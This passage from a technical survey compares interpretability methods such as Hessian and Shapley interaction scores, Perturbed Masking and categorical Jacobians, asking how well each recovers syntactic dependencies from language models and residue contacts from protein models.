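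The mixed derivative for two words is the same in either order of differentiation, so it can't show which word is the head. It also requires a single output for the whole sentence, such as an acceptability rating, whereas each row of an influence matrix has its own output.

The two notions coincide in one case, the contrastive scores of Yin and Neubig, which explain the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". Suppose this difference is 3 after "keys" and −2 after "key", so changing the subject shifts it by 5. This shift is also the interaction between subject number and verb number in the log-probability of the verb, because it equals the effect of changing the verb after "keys" minus the effect of the same change after "key". A contrastive score is therefore an interaction score in which the second change is swapping the verb for its foil. Most dependencies have no natural foil,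 so researchers need a more general method.

### The Hessian

The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of one output. If tokens $i$ and $j$ have embeddings of $d$ numbers each, their part of it is the $d \times d$ block

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

As with the Jacobian, one has to reduce each block to a single number. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) compares several ways to score interactions. Its plain Hessian score squares the second derivatives, which removes their sign. Hessian times input is the counterpart of gradient times input and can be written as $x_i^\top H_{ij}\,x_j$.

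A 14-word sentence in RoBERTa-base, a masked model with 768-dimensional embeddings, has 10,752 input numbers, so the full Hessian contains about 116 million second derivatives. Hessian times input doesn't require all of them. A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by a chosen vector without constructing the matrix, and takes about as much compute as a few backward passes. If the vector contains the embedding of token $i$ and zeros elsewhere, one product gives the scores between token $i$ and every other token, so 14 products are enough for the sentence.

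Second derivatives fail completely in some networks. The ReLU activation, $\max(0, x)$, has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A network made only of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear: its slope changes abruptly at certain boundaries but is constant between them. Its Hessian is therefore zero almost everywhere, even if its inputs interact strongly. For inputs of +1 and −1, for example,

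$$s\,v = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-v) - 1,$$

so a tiny ReLU network can check agreement perfectly. At $s = v = 1$, its mixed derivative is zero.

Transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. Many, including BERT and RoBERTa, also use smooth activations. ReLUs add no curvature of their own. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) uses this fact to derive the Hessian of a ReLU transformer with respect to the model's weights.

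Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, a smooth approximation that gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ increases. This requires no retraining. But smoothing alone doesn't solve the problem, because second-order scores can suffer from saturation too. In the agreement network, the mixed derivative at $s = v = 1$ is 0.21 with $\beta = 1$ but about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ with $\beta = 10$, because the curvature is concentrated around $s + v = 0$, away from the actual sentence.

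### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues deal with saturation by applying integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input, to their own output. The result measures how much token $j$ contributes to the contribution of token $i$. For two different inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ and baseline values $x_i'$ and $x_j'$,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta,$$

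where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now both measure progress along the path. The scores for all pairs, including each input paired with itself, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

For $f = sv + a$ with $s = v = 1$ and a baseline of zero, the subject–verb pair scores 0.25 in each direction, and the subject and verb each score 0.25 when paired with themselves. Half of the joint effect therefore goes to the individual words. The subject has no effect of its own here, since changing $s$ while $v$ is zero leaves $f$ unchanged. This conflicts with Janizek and colleagues' interpretation of self-scores as the main effect of each input after subtracting its interactions.

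The baseline also matters, because the path has to cross the region where the function curves. In the smoothed agreement network with $\beta = 10$, a path from a singular subject and verb to plural ones gives an interaction of about 0.69. A path from zero starts at the bend, where the factor $\alpha\beta$ is zero, and gives less than 0.1.

On a simulated task with ten inputs and known interactions, Integrated Hessians identified the strongest interactions better than any other method Janizek and colleagues tested except an approximate Shapley index, which took far more computation. They also applied the method to DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In "this movie was not bad", the words "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" is negative by itself.

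In another of their examples, several negative adjectives described the same film. "Movie" interacted negatively with each adjective, but the adjectives interacted positively with one another. Once one adjective has made the review negative, the next adds less. Such adjectives all depend on the same noun, so this saturation can produce interactions between words that have no direct link in the gold tree.

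### Shapley interaction indices

One can also measure interactions by removing words. Let $f(T)$ be the model's output when only the words in the set $T$ are present and a baseline input replaces the rest. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain, the discrete derivative for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}f(T) = f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T).$$

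The discrete interaction score for words $i$ and $j$ is zero if adding word $i$ has the same effect whether or not word $j$ is present. The score works for any network, including a piecewise linear one, because it compares outputs instead of slopes.

The result may depend on which other words are in $T$. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-2-|T|)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}f(T),$$

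where $n$ is the number of words and the sum covers every set $T$ that excludes $i$ and $j$. The weights give each size of $T$ the same total influence on the average.

Shapley values for single inputs are popular partly because they are the only scores that satisfy four reasonable axioms, one of which is that the scores add up to the total change in output. Tsai and colleagues point out that these axioms no longer determine a unique score once pairs are involved, so each index adds or drops a requirement. Scores from the Shapley interaction index need not add up to the total change, while the Shapley–Taylor index preserves the total by assigning the effects of larger groups to the pairs. In the example with $s = v = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, both indices give the subject–verb pair a score of 1. The Shapley interaction index is used alongside ordinary Shapley values, which are 0.5 for each of the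 three words and already add up to the whole output of 1.5. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the subject and the verb individual scores of 0 and the adverb 0.5.

A third removal method, pair ablation, measures how far the output falls when both words are removed. This includes each word's separate effect, so it is not an interaction score. The table compares the methods on the example, with zero as the baseline.

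| Method | Subject–verb | Subject–adverb | Verb–adverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian times input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair ablation | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Pair ablation ranks the subject and verb last, even though they are the only pair that interacts. Removing the subject already eliminates the agreement term, so also removing the verb doesn't reduce the model's output any further, whereas also removing the adverb does.

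Pair ablation's advantage is speed. A 14-word sentence has 91 pairs of words, so the method takes 92 forward passes. Exact Shapley indices need the output for every subset of the words, which takes 16,384 passes for 14 words and more than a million for 20. Integrated Hessians avoid this exponential growth but need second derivatives at many points along the path.

### Languages with known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema began with artificial languages because nobody knows for certain which words a model combines when it processes English. They trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from minimally corrupted ones until the networks classified every training and test string correctly. They argue that a network can achieve this only by following the language's rule, so a faithful method should give high interaction scores to symbols that the rule connects.

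They measured success by average relative rank, on a reversed scale where 1 rather than 0 means the correct partner always has the highest score. Random scoring still gives an average rank of 0.5.

Their main test used strings of round and square brackets, such as "([])[]", with up to 20 symbols and four levels of nesting. Each opening bracket has exactly one matching closing bracket. The results below are for an LSTM, and the paper reports similar results for transformers. The columns show what replaced the removed brackets.

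| Method | Zero vector | Opposite type of bracket | Brackets from well-formed strings | Brackets sampled to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – |

The plain Hessian, which uses no baseline, scored 0.413, and Hessian times input scored 0.542. Saturation might explain these scores, because a network that is certain about every string probably has an almost flat output around each one. The zero second derivatives of ReLU networks can't explain them, because an LSTM has smooth activations.

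The opposite-bracket baseline works so well because replacing both round brackets of a matching pair with square ones leaves the string well-formed, while replacing two brackets from different pairs breaks it. If the output is 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, the discrete derivative with all other brackets unchanged is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$ for a matching pair and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for two brackets from different pairs. The second value isn't zero because a string is well-formed only if all its pairs match. Even in a network that follows the bracket-matching rule perfectly, a bracket's partner is therefore identified by having the highest score, not just a nonzero one.

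If pair ablation uses the score for "well-formed" as its output, removing a matching pair causes the smallest drop under the published formula, not the largest. The perfect rank therefore implies that the calculation reversed the sign somewhere, perhaps by using the classifier's other output.

The derivative methods were unstable across two simpler tests. In one language, the only rule was that the first two symbols must be identical. The plain Hessian scored 0.93 there, higher than any other method with a zero baseline. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with baselines from well-formed strings and 0.31 with baselines from corrupted ones. On palindromes, where each symbol in the first half determines one in the second, the plain Hessian fell to 0.52, and Integrated Hessians reached at most 0.69. Pair ablation and the Shapley interaction index reached 1.00 in both languages with the right baseline.

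### English acceptability judgements

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested English with RoBERTa-base, which they had trained further on CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. The output was the model's acceptability judgement. For each word, they ranked its interactions with the other words and recorded the rank of its head in a tree from an automatic parser.

They used only sentences of at most 14 words, so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly, and left out any sentence with a word that the tokenizer had split. This left about 60% of the validation set. Computing the full Hessian was too computationally demanding, so they report no English results for the plain second derivative.

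| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Words sampled separately | Words sampled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The best result, 0.757, means that in a ten-word sentence the head ranks about third among the nine other words, while random scores would put it fifth. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that interactions align with dependency structure to some degree.

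That conclusion needs a comparison with a distance baseline, which they do not report. If a word near the middle of a ten-word sentence has its head one word away half the time, two words away a quarter of the time and three words away a quarter of the time, ranking by distance alone gives an average of 0.75. The true distribution in these sentences may differ, but about half of English dependencies join neighbours, so 0.757 is weak evidence of anything beyond proximity.

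Average relative rank was lower in longer sentences, with a correlation of −0.38 for pair ablation with the padding token. Jumelet and Zuidema find this unsurprising because longer sentences contain more words that could outrank the head, but the measure already adjusts for the number of words, and random scores average 0.5 at any length. The interaction scores seem to follow the tree less closely in longer sentences, so the results might have been worse without the 14-word limit.

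They also checked whether the match with the tree was better for sentences the model considered acceptable. The correlation was statistically significant but weak, at 0.14. They take this to mean that the structure they extracted only partly determines the model's judgement. The parser may also contribute to the weak correlation, since its trees for unacceptable sentences may not be meaningful.

The choice of output is another difficulty. In the example at the start of this section, the adverb simply added to the score. A real acceptability judgement is more like the bracket test, where one error makes the whole string wrong, so any two words that are each necessary for acceptability will interact, even if no dependency links them.

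### The attribution generalisation problem

Results on the artificial languages did not reliably show which methods could be trusted on English, as they were meant to. A zero vector was among the worst baselines for brackets, where the Shapley indices scored below 0.6 with it, but it gave those indices their best results on English. Pair ablation scored 0.938 on brackets when the missing symbols were sampled jointly, but the same approach scored 0.491 on English, which is no better than chance. The ranking of the methods carried over somewhat better. With each method's best baseline, Integrated Hessians ranked below pair ablation and both Shapley indices in both tests.

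Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem: a method that succeeds on a small model whose rule is known may not be faithful on a large model of natural language. They also offer another explanation, that the bracket results did generalise and RoBERTa relies on dependencies less than they expected. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because a low score on English could come from the method or from the model.

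The results for Integrated Hessians on simulated data are arguably another case of the same problem. The method did very well when the target was a sum of interactions between pairs of independent inputs, but much worse on brackets and words, which depend on one another.

One response is to make the artificial language more realistic. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes a grammar with 2.5 million rules, learned from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. The grammar generated 7.5 million training sentences, so the exact source of the data is known even though the vocabulary has more than 54,000 words. Jumelet used probes and measured training progress in the experiments on this corpus, but left interaction scores for future work. Jumelet also writes that the focus on feature interactions may have been "suboptimal", because methods tied to particular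 model components might have fewer problems with faithfulness.

### Interactions and syntactic distance

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, tested interactions in ordinary word prediction and controlled for distance, which the acceptability study had not done. They used BERT, a masked model, and GPT-2, a causal model, on Wikipedia text. For each pair of context words, they replaced one word, the other, and both with a padding token and computed

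$$\frac{\lVert f(\text{all}) - f(\text{without } i) - f(\text{without } j) + f(\text{without both})\rVert}{\lVert f(\text{all})\rVert},$$

where $f$ is the vector of probabilities for the predicted token. They call this a Shapley–Taylor index, but it uses only one discrete derivative, with all the other words present. It therefore takes four forward passes for a pair, however long the sentence is.

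Position had the largest influence on the interaction. In both models, the interaction weakened as the two words got further from each other and from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that matched on both distances. Within each group of matched pairs, they correlated the interaction with syntactic distance, the number of dependency links on the path between the two words.

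Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so words closer together in the tree interacted more strongly. The relationship was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for words far apart in the sentence. This is better evidence that the scores reflect syntax than the acceptability results are, because proximity in the sentence can't explain it. But a trend over many pairs doesn't mean that a word interacts most strongly with its head, and Singhvi and colleagues did not build trees from the scores.

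Their other results suggest that the interactions reflect more than syntax. Words within a fixed expression such as "break a leg" often interacted more than other pairs at the same distance. These words are usually close together in the parse tree as well, so idioms could account for part of the correlation. In a multilingual masked model, pieces of the same word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens. Singhvi and colleagues suggest this is because the rest of a word makes a missing piece easy to predict. Tokenization is therefore likely to affect the result when interactions are summed over subwords.

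### A Hessian-based score for causal models

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) applied second derivatives to much larger causal models, including one with 70 billion parameters. HETA gives each context token a single score for each predicted token. It takes a weighted sum of a Hessian term and the change in the predicted distribution when the context token is masked, then multiplies that sum by a measure of how much attention carries from the context token to the prediction.

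HETA estimates the Hessian term for token $i$ by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s that are zero outside that token's embedding, then keeping only the part of each product that belongs to the same token. The estimate therefore depends on $H_{ii}$, which describes how a token's effect changes as that token changes, and not on the blocks $H_{ij}$ that link different tokens. For $f = sv + a$, the second derivative with respect to each single input is zero, so this term would be zero for all three words and miss the agreement. Pramanik and colleagues also assume that the blocks between tokens are negligible when they argue that the scores approximately add up to the total effect of the context.

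One test of HETA perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures the change in the model's output. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, HETA averaged 9.78 on this test over three datasets, compared with 2.89 for the Hessian term alone. The gain evidently comes from combining the Hessian term with HETA's other components, so it provides little evidence about second derivatives in particular.

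None of their experiments compares the scores with dependency trees. The Long-Range Agreement dataset tests related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" with distracting sentences between them, rather than grammatical agreement. The experiment closest to syntax rewrites active sentences as passive ones and checks whether the tokens keep the same ranking. The full method had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the Hessian term alone had 0.54. Scores do well on this test by staying the same when the grammar changes, so it does not measure how well they recover the grammar.

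A syntactic test would need the second derivatives between different tokens, which HETA discards. Each of HETA's Hessian-vector products already contains those between the chosen token and all the others, so keeping them would take almost no extra computation.

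## Masking and substitution as measures of influence

Derivatives describe how a model's output responds to a slight change in an embedding. A more direct way to measure a word's influence is to hide or replace the word and record how much the output changes. Wu and colleagues did this for every pair of words in a sentence and built complete dependency trees from the results, without training anything on parses. No equivalent test exists for trees built from gradients, and this experiment is the closest to one.

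### Perturbed Masking

Their method, Perturbed Masking, relies on BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. To measure how much word $j$ influences word $i$, one proceeds as follows:

1. Mask word $i$, run BERT, and record the hidden state at position $i$.
2. Mask word $j$ as well, run BERT again, and record the new hidden state at position $i$.
3. Take the Euclidean distance between the two states.

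In symbols, if $h_i(S)$ is the hidden state at position $i$ when the words in the set $S$ are masked, the score is

$$\text{score}_{j \to i} = \lVert h_i(\{i\}) - h_i(\{i,j\}) \rVert_2.$$

In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", suppose word $i$ is "are". When only the verb is masked, BERT's input still includes the plural subject. Masking "keys" as well removes that evidence, so the state at the verb's position should change a lot. Masking the second "the" instead should change it much less.

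Word $i$ has to be masked in both runs so that BERT relies on the other words to predict it. If "are" is visible, BERT can identify the verb as plural without "keys", so hiding "keys" may barely affect the state at the verb. Masking word $i$ also fits how BERT was trained. The training procedure selected 15% of tokens for prediction, replaced 80% of these with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged.

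Wu and colleagues also tried measuring the change in the probability of the actual word $i$ when word $j$ is masked. This score uses only that probability, whereas the distance uses every component of the hidden state.

### How accurate the trees are

They tested the trees on 7,422 short *Wall Street Journal* sentences and on the 1,000 English sentences of PUD, the parallel treebank where the neighbour chain had already proved a strong baseline. The table gives the percentage of words with the correct head (UAS).

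| Trees | Short *Wall Street Journal* sentences | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state distance, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Change in probability, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Hidden-state distance, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Untrained BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Next word as head | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Previous word as head | 20.6 | 10.7 |

Wu and colleagues supplied the gold root for every row.

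The best trees are far more accurate than those from untrained BERT, so training matters. But they beat the better neighbour chain by only 9.1 points on the short sentences and 6.7 on PUD. In a 20-word sentence, 6.7 points is between one and two extra correct heads. On PUD, replacing the hidden-state distance or allowing crossing links makes the trees slightly less accurate than the chain.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dependencies they recover are mostly simple and local. In *Does syntax matter?*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021) confirmed this on restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and tweets. About 70% of the links in trees from BERT and the similar model RoBERTa joined neighbouring words, compared with about 50% in trees from a trained parser. Dai, Yan and colleagues allowed links to cross, so the extra short links don't come from a ban on crossing, which would favour them.

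The scores depend on more than proximity. In the phrase "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", both "media" and "on" are next to "transitions", but Wu and colleagues found a much stronger influence between "media" and "transitions" than between "on" and "transitions", as the parse tree would suggest. This is a single example, though, and "media" may simply be a better clue to "transitions" than "on" is.

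### A lower bound, and a test of usefulness

The paper's reviewers found the scores underwhelming, and Wu and colleagues responded in the published version. They argue that low scores don't show that BERT captures little syntax or that trained probes are wrong. Their method doesn't push the trees towards the linguists' design, so the trees may not match it closely. In their view, the trees show BERT's own "natural" syntax, and the scores are a lower bound that better extraction methods could raise.

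The lower-bound interpretation is reasonable, provided one measures from the neighbour chain rather than zero. The claim about natural syntax is harder to assess, because any mismatch with the gold trees could count as BERT's own grammar. It needs a test that doesn't depend on those trees.

Wu and colleagues tested BERT's trees on the task of identifying the opinion a review expresses about one particular thing. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the opinion is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads. They used an existing network that gives more weight to words close to the target in a dependency tree, and swapped in different trees. For laptop reviews, accuracy was 76.0% with BERT's trees, 76.1% with a parser's trees and 74.4% with chains that link each word to its neighbour. For restaurant reviews, the figures were 81.2%, 81.0% and 80.8% in the same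 order, which are too close together to show much.

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison with more networks, and the result didn't hold up. With a network that makes fuller use of the tree, BERT's trees gave 75.2% on laptop reviews, against 76.5% for the parser's. When they extracted trees from RoBERTa after training it on the opinion task, these trees beat the parser's by about 1.1 points on average, apparently because they tended to link the thing under review directly to the opinion words about it. A tree can therefore do better on this task by departing from the syntactic parse, so usefulness here isn't good evidence that BERT's trees are a form of syntax.

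### A gradient as an estimate of masking

Masking and gradients measure the same function in different ways. Suppose word $i$ is masked throughout and every other word except $j$ stays fixed. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state at position $i$ when word $j$ has the embedding $x$. If $x_j$ is the word's actual embedding and $m$ is the embedding of the mask token, then masking word $j$ moves the input by $\delta = m - x_j$. The output changes by

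$$h(x_j + \delta) - h(x_j) = J_{j \to i}\,\delta + \text{terms of second and higher order in } \delta.$$

Perturbed Masking computes the left side exactly and takes its length. The first term on the right, the Jacobian times the displacement, estimates the same change using only the slope at the actual word.

The change in output from masking a word equals its first-order estimate if the function is linear between the embeddings of the word and the mask token. Curvature can make them differ. Suppose the embedding and the output are single numbers, with $h(x) = x^2$, $x_j = 3$ for the word and $m = 1$ for the mask token. Masking changes the output from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The slope at 3 is 6 and the displacement is −2, so the first-order estimate is −12. The difference of 4 comes from the curvature.

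A gradient can also miss an effect completely. For $h(x) = (x-3)^2$, the slope at 3 is zero, although masking changes the output by 4. Saturation causes a similar problem. Averaging the slope over the line from $x_j$ to $m$ would give the exact change. Integrated gradients do this if the mask token is the baseline and only word $j$ moves, but the standard version moves all the words together.

The usual gradient scores differ from masking in a second way, because they don't use the displacement $m - x_j$. Gradient times input uses a displacement to the zero vector, and the gradient norm considers the most sensitive direction, whichever that is. This can change the ranking even when the function is perfectly linear. Suppose masking either of two words moves its embedding by $(0, 2)$, and the Jacobians for the two words are

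$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Masking the first word changes the output by $(0, 2)$ and masking the second changes it by $(0, 4)$, so the second has more influence. But the largest effect of a displacement of length 1 is 5 for the first word and 2 for the second, so a score based on the norm ranks the first word higher. To approximate masking, a gradient-based score should therefore multiply the gradient by the actual displacement to the mask token.

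The same gradient also gives a rough estimate of the effect of replacing a word with any other. If $g$ is the gradient of a single output number with respect to $x_j$, the embedding of word $j$, and $e_w$ is the embedding of another word $w$, then substituting $w$ for word $j$ changes the output by about $g \cdot (e_w - x_j)$. Each replacement takes one dot product to estimate, with no further runs of the model.

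### Costs

For a sentence of $n$ words, Perturbed Masking as described needs $n$ inputs with one mask and $n(n-1)$ with two, or $n^2$ in total. Masking word $i$ and then word $j$ gives the same input as masking them in the opposite order, so half of the two-mask inputs are redundant. Gradients need one backward pass for each target word. The table compares the number of passes for a 20-word sentence, assuming that each gradient target is a single number.

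| Setting | Masking or substitution | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Masked model, target word hidden | 210 forward | 20 forward, 20 backward |
| Masked model, target word visible | 21 forward | 1 forward, 20 backward |
| Causal model | 20 forward | 1 forward, 19 backward |

Hiding the target word therefore makes the computation quadratic. A causal model predicts each word before reading it, so the target is already hidden. One run with a changed word shows the effect on every later prediction, so gradients save little or no computation there, unless the researcher wants to try many substitutes for each word.

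Even in a masked model, gradients take this little compute only for a single output number, such as the probability or logit of the actual word. The more accurate version of Perturbed Masking uses the whole hidden state, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base. Computing $J_{j \to i}\,\delta$ exactly for every pair would take either 380 passes of forward-mode differentiation, which carries one displacement through the network at a time, or 768 backward passes for each target word. Backward passes from random combinations of the 768 numbers can estimate the length of $J_{j \to i}\,\delta$, but even ten for each of the 20 target words add up to 200 passes.

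So the low-compute gradient is closest to the probability-based score, which fell just short of the neighbour chain on PUD. Gradient trees might do better with the logit or another target that Liu and colleagues propose in place of the probability. But the masking results give no reason to expect 41.7% from 20 backward passes.

### Unusual inputs and displacements that match no word

Masked sentences of ordinary length resemble BERT's training inputs, so the common objection that masking gives a model unfamiliar inputs is weak for them. BERT's training masked about 12% of tokens, and two masks in a 20-word sentence hide 10%. Two masks hide half of "dogs chase small cats", however, so the scores for very short sentences come from less typical inputs. The objection is also stronger for causal models, which have no mask token.

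Masking one word at a time can also understate the influence of redundant words. In "These keys are", masking either "These" or "keys" may barely change the prediction of "are", because the other word still marks the subject as plural. Only masking both, as in pair ablation, would reveal their effect.

Gradients avoid unusual inputs because they are computed on the actual sentence. But they measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's embedding, and the changed embedding matches no word. BERT's training adjusted its output for the embeddings of actual tokens and did not directly control its output between them. The gradient at "keys" may therefore be a poor guide to how the output would change if the word were "key".

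Replacing a word with another real word avoids both problems, but the result depends on the choice of word. Replacing "keys" with "doors" keeps the plural, while replacing it with "key" changes little except the number. Trying each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary at every position in a 20-word sentence would take about 600,000 inputs. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* uses a small sample of substitutes, but it uses them to analyze attention weights. Researchers can try every substitute in biological sequences, which have only a few possible letters.

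*Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues, 2025) compared substitution, masking and gradients directly. The researchers used a masked model trained on fungal DNA and looked at the genes for 172 yeast transfer RNAs, molecules that fold so that certain known letters pair up. For every two positions, they replaced the letter at one with each of the other three letters and recorded the largest change in the log-odds of any letter at the other position. These scores identified the known pairs almost perfectly, and both masking and gradients did worse. The methods ranked similarly for the two ends of introns, the segments that cells cut out of RNA.

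This is good evidence for substitution, but the comparison may be unfair to the other two methods. The target letter stayed visible in the masking test, so the model could often have worked out the masked letter from its partner. The gradient score was the largest absolute derivative for any letter, and the derivative for the letter already there was not subtracted. If the derivatives were 5.0 for the present letter and 5.1 for its replacement, the score would be at least 5.1, while the estimated effect of the substitution would be only 0.1.

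### The categorical Jacobian

Proteins provide a more extensive test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of 20 types, and it folds so that residues far apart in the chain can end up next to each other. Laboratories can measure these contacts, which makes them a useful check on influence scores. Linguists can disagree about whether "to" or "cabinet" is the head, but the only dispute about which residues touch is over the exact distance that counts as contact.

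Models such as ESM-2 learn to predict masked residues just as BERT learns to predict masked words. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, developed the categorical Jacobian to recover contacts from such models without any training on known structures. For a protein of $L$ residues, they change each position to each of the 20 amino acids, run the model, and subtract the original logits from the new ones. This gives a table

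$$J[i, a, j, b] = \text{change in the logit of } b \text{ at position } j \text{ when position } i \text{ becomes } a.$$

Each pair of positions has a block of 400 numbers. Zhang and colleagues centre the table, make it symmetric, and then reduce each block to one score, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The last step, average product correction, removes the effect of positions that have high scores with everything. It replaces each score $c_{ij}$ with

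$$c_{ij} - \frac{r_i\,k_j}{t},$$

where $r_i$ is the total of row $i$, $k_j$ is the total of column $j$ and $t$ is the total of the whole matrix. If a score is 3, its row and column total 10 and 6, and the matrix totals 60, then the expected score is 1 and the corrected score is 2. Text has the same problem, since some tokens influence nearly everything after them. Wu and colleagues built their trees from uncorrected distances, so the correction would be an easy improvement to try.

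Zhang and colleagues evaluated only residues more than 24 positions apart, so a method could not score well by linking neighbours. They took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs in each of 1,431 proteins and measured the percentage that were real contacts. The categorical Jacobian of a 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model averaged 80%, compared with 67% for a classical linear method that detects positions that vary together across related proteins, and 87% for a predictor trained on known contacts. No masking method has come as close to a trained predictor in recovering syntax.

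They also tested how the size of the change matters. In a linear model, dividing the change in output by the size of the change in input gives the same Jacobian whatever that size is. In ESM-2, small changes to the numerical encoding of a residue gave less accurate contacts than large ones, and replacing the residue entirely gave the most accurate. The model is therefore nonlinear enough between amino acids that the gradient loses information. This is the clearest evidence for preferring substitution to gradients, although it comes from proteins. In text, Liu and colleagues found in ablation tests that gradients predicted the effect of removing a token far better than chance.

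Changing one residue at a time was enough because the model gives a separate prediction at every position, so the effect of one residue on the prediction for another already measures how the two combine. Interaction scores instead change two residues at once and compare the result with the separate changes. For 200 residues, single changes take 3,800 runs and double changes take about 7 million.

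Zhang and colleagues masked everything except two 11-residue segments that touch, then gradually revealed the residues around them. For nearby segments, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once about 16 residues were revealed on each side. Revealing residues at random was only about a third as effective. They conclude that the model has memorised which short patterns go together. The categorical Jacobian recovers real structure from ESM-2, but the model probably finds that structure by looking up familiar patterns, so high accuracy doesn't mean that it has learned the physics of folding.

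### Attention heads and causal models

Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, recovered the same contacts with much less computation by ranking a model's attention heads by how well their weights matched the contacts in just ten proteins, then averaging the ten best heads. This method takes one forward pass per protein, while the categorical Jacobian takes about $19L$, one for each alternative amino acid at each position.

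The main test used 29 proteins whose structures became public after ESM-2's training data was collected and whose sequences don't closely resemble any in a large protein database. With the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the averaged heads reached 45.9% precision and the categorical Jacobian reached 36.9%. The heads also led by 5.9 to 9.4 points with three other models. With the smallest ESM-2 model, however, the categorical Jacobian did slightly better on an older benchmark. Adding the Jacobian's scores to those of the heads brought no improvement, so Thorstenson found no sign that it captures contacts the heads miss.

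The best single attention head matched the categorical Jacobian, although the comparison is slightly uneven because choosing the heads requires ten proteins with known contacts and the Jacobian requires none. The Jacobian's thousands of substitutions may therefore use a lot of computation to reconstruct information that the attention weights already contain.

Both methods scored 30 to 36 points higher on the older benchmark than on the new proteins. Thorstenson treats this gap as an upper limit on how much the models' exposure to similar proteins had inflated earlier results, since the new proteins may also be harder.

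Some models have no suitable logits, so Thorstenson also built a version of the categorical Jacobian that measures changes in the hidden state, much as Perturbed Masking does. On the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the two versions were equally accurate on the older benchmark, at 73%. For RNA, however, *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (Teng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states gave a clearer signal, and attributes the noise in the logits to RNA's small alphabet. A similar effect may help explain why Wu and colleagues got better trees from hidden states than from the probability of one word, since one number or a handful may not reflect changes that appear in a longer list.

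Both of Thorstenson's methods failed on two causal protein models, ProGen2-large and ProGen2-xlarge. On ProGen2-xlarge, precision was 11% for the averaged heads and 6% for the hidden-state Jacobian. Thorstenson suggests that models may need training with context on both sides of a residue to represent contacts in this form, but notes that the two models belong to one family and differ from the others in more than the direction of their context.

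Part of the failure might also come from the measurement. A causal model uses the state at position $j$ to predict residue $j+1$, while the score counts any change in that state as evidence about residue $j$. Shifting the scores by one position would test this. Causal models of biological sequences also don't always lose the signal. Among the DNA models that Tomaz da Silva and colleagues compared, those trained on several species captured at least some transfer RNA structure regardless of their design. The causal model Evo still had trouble at the start of each gene, probably because it couldn't recognise the gene until it had read enough of it. Running Evo on the opposite strand as well reduced the problem, but that fix isn't available for English text.

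The ProGen2 result is still a reason for caution about syntax, because most of the evidence that masking recovers trees comes from BERT, and almost all large language models are now causal.

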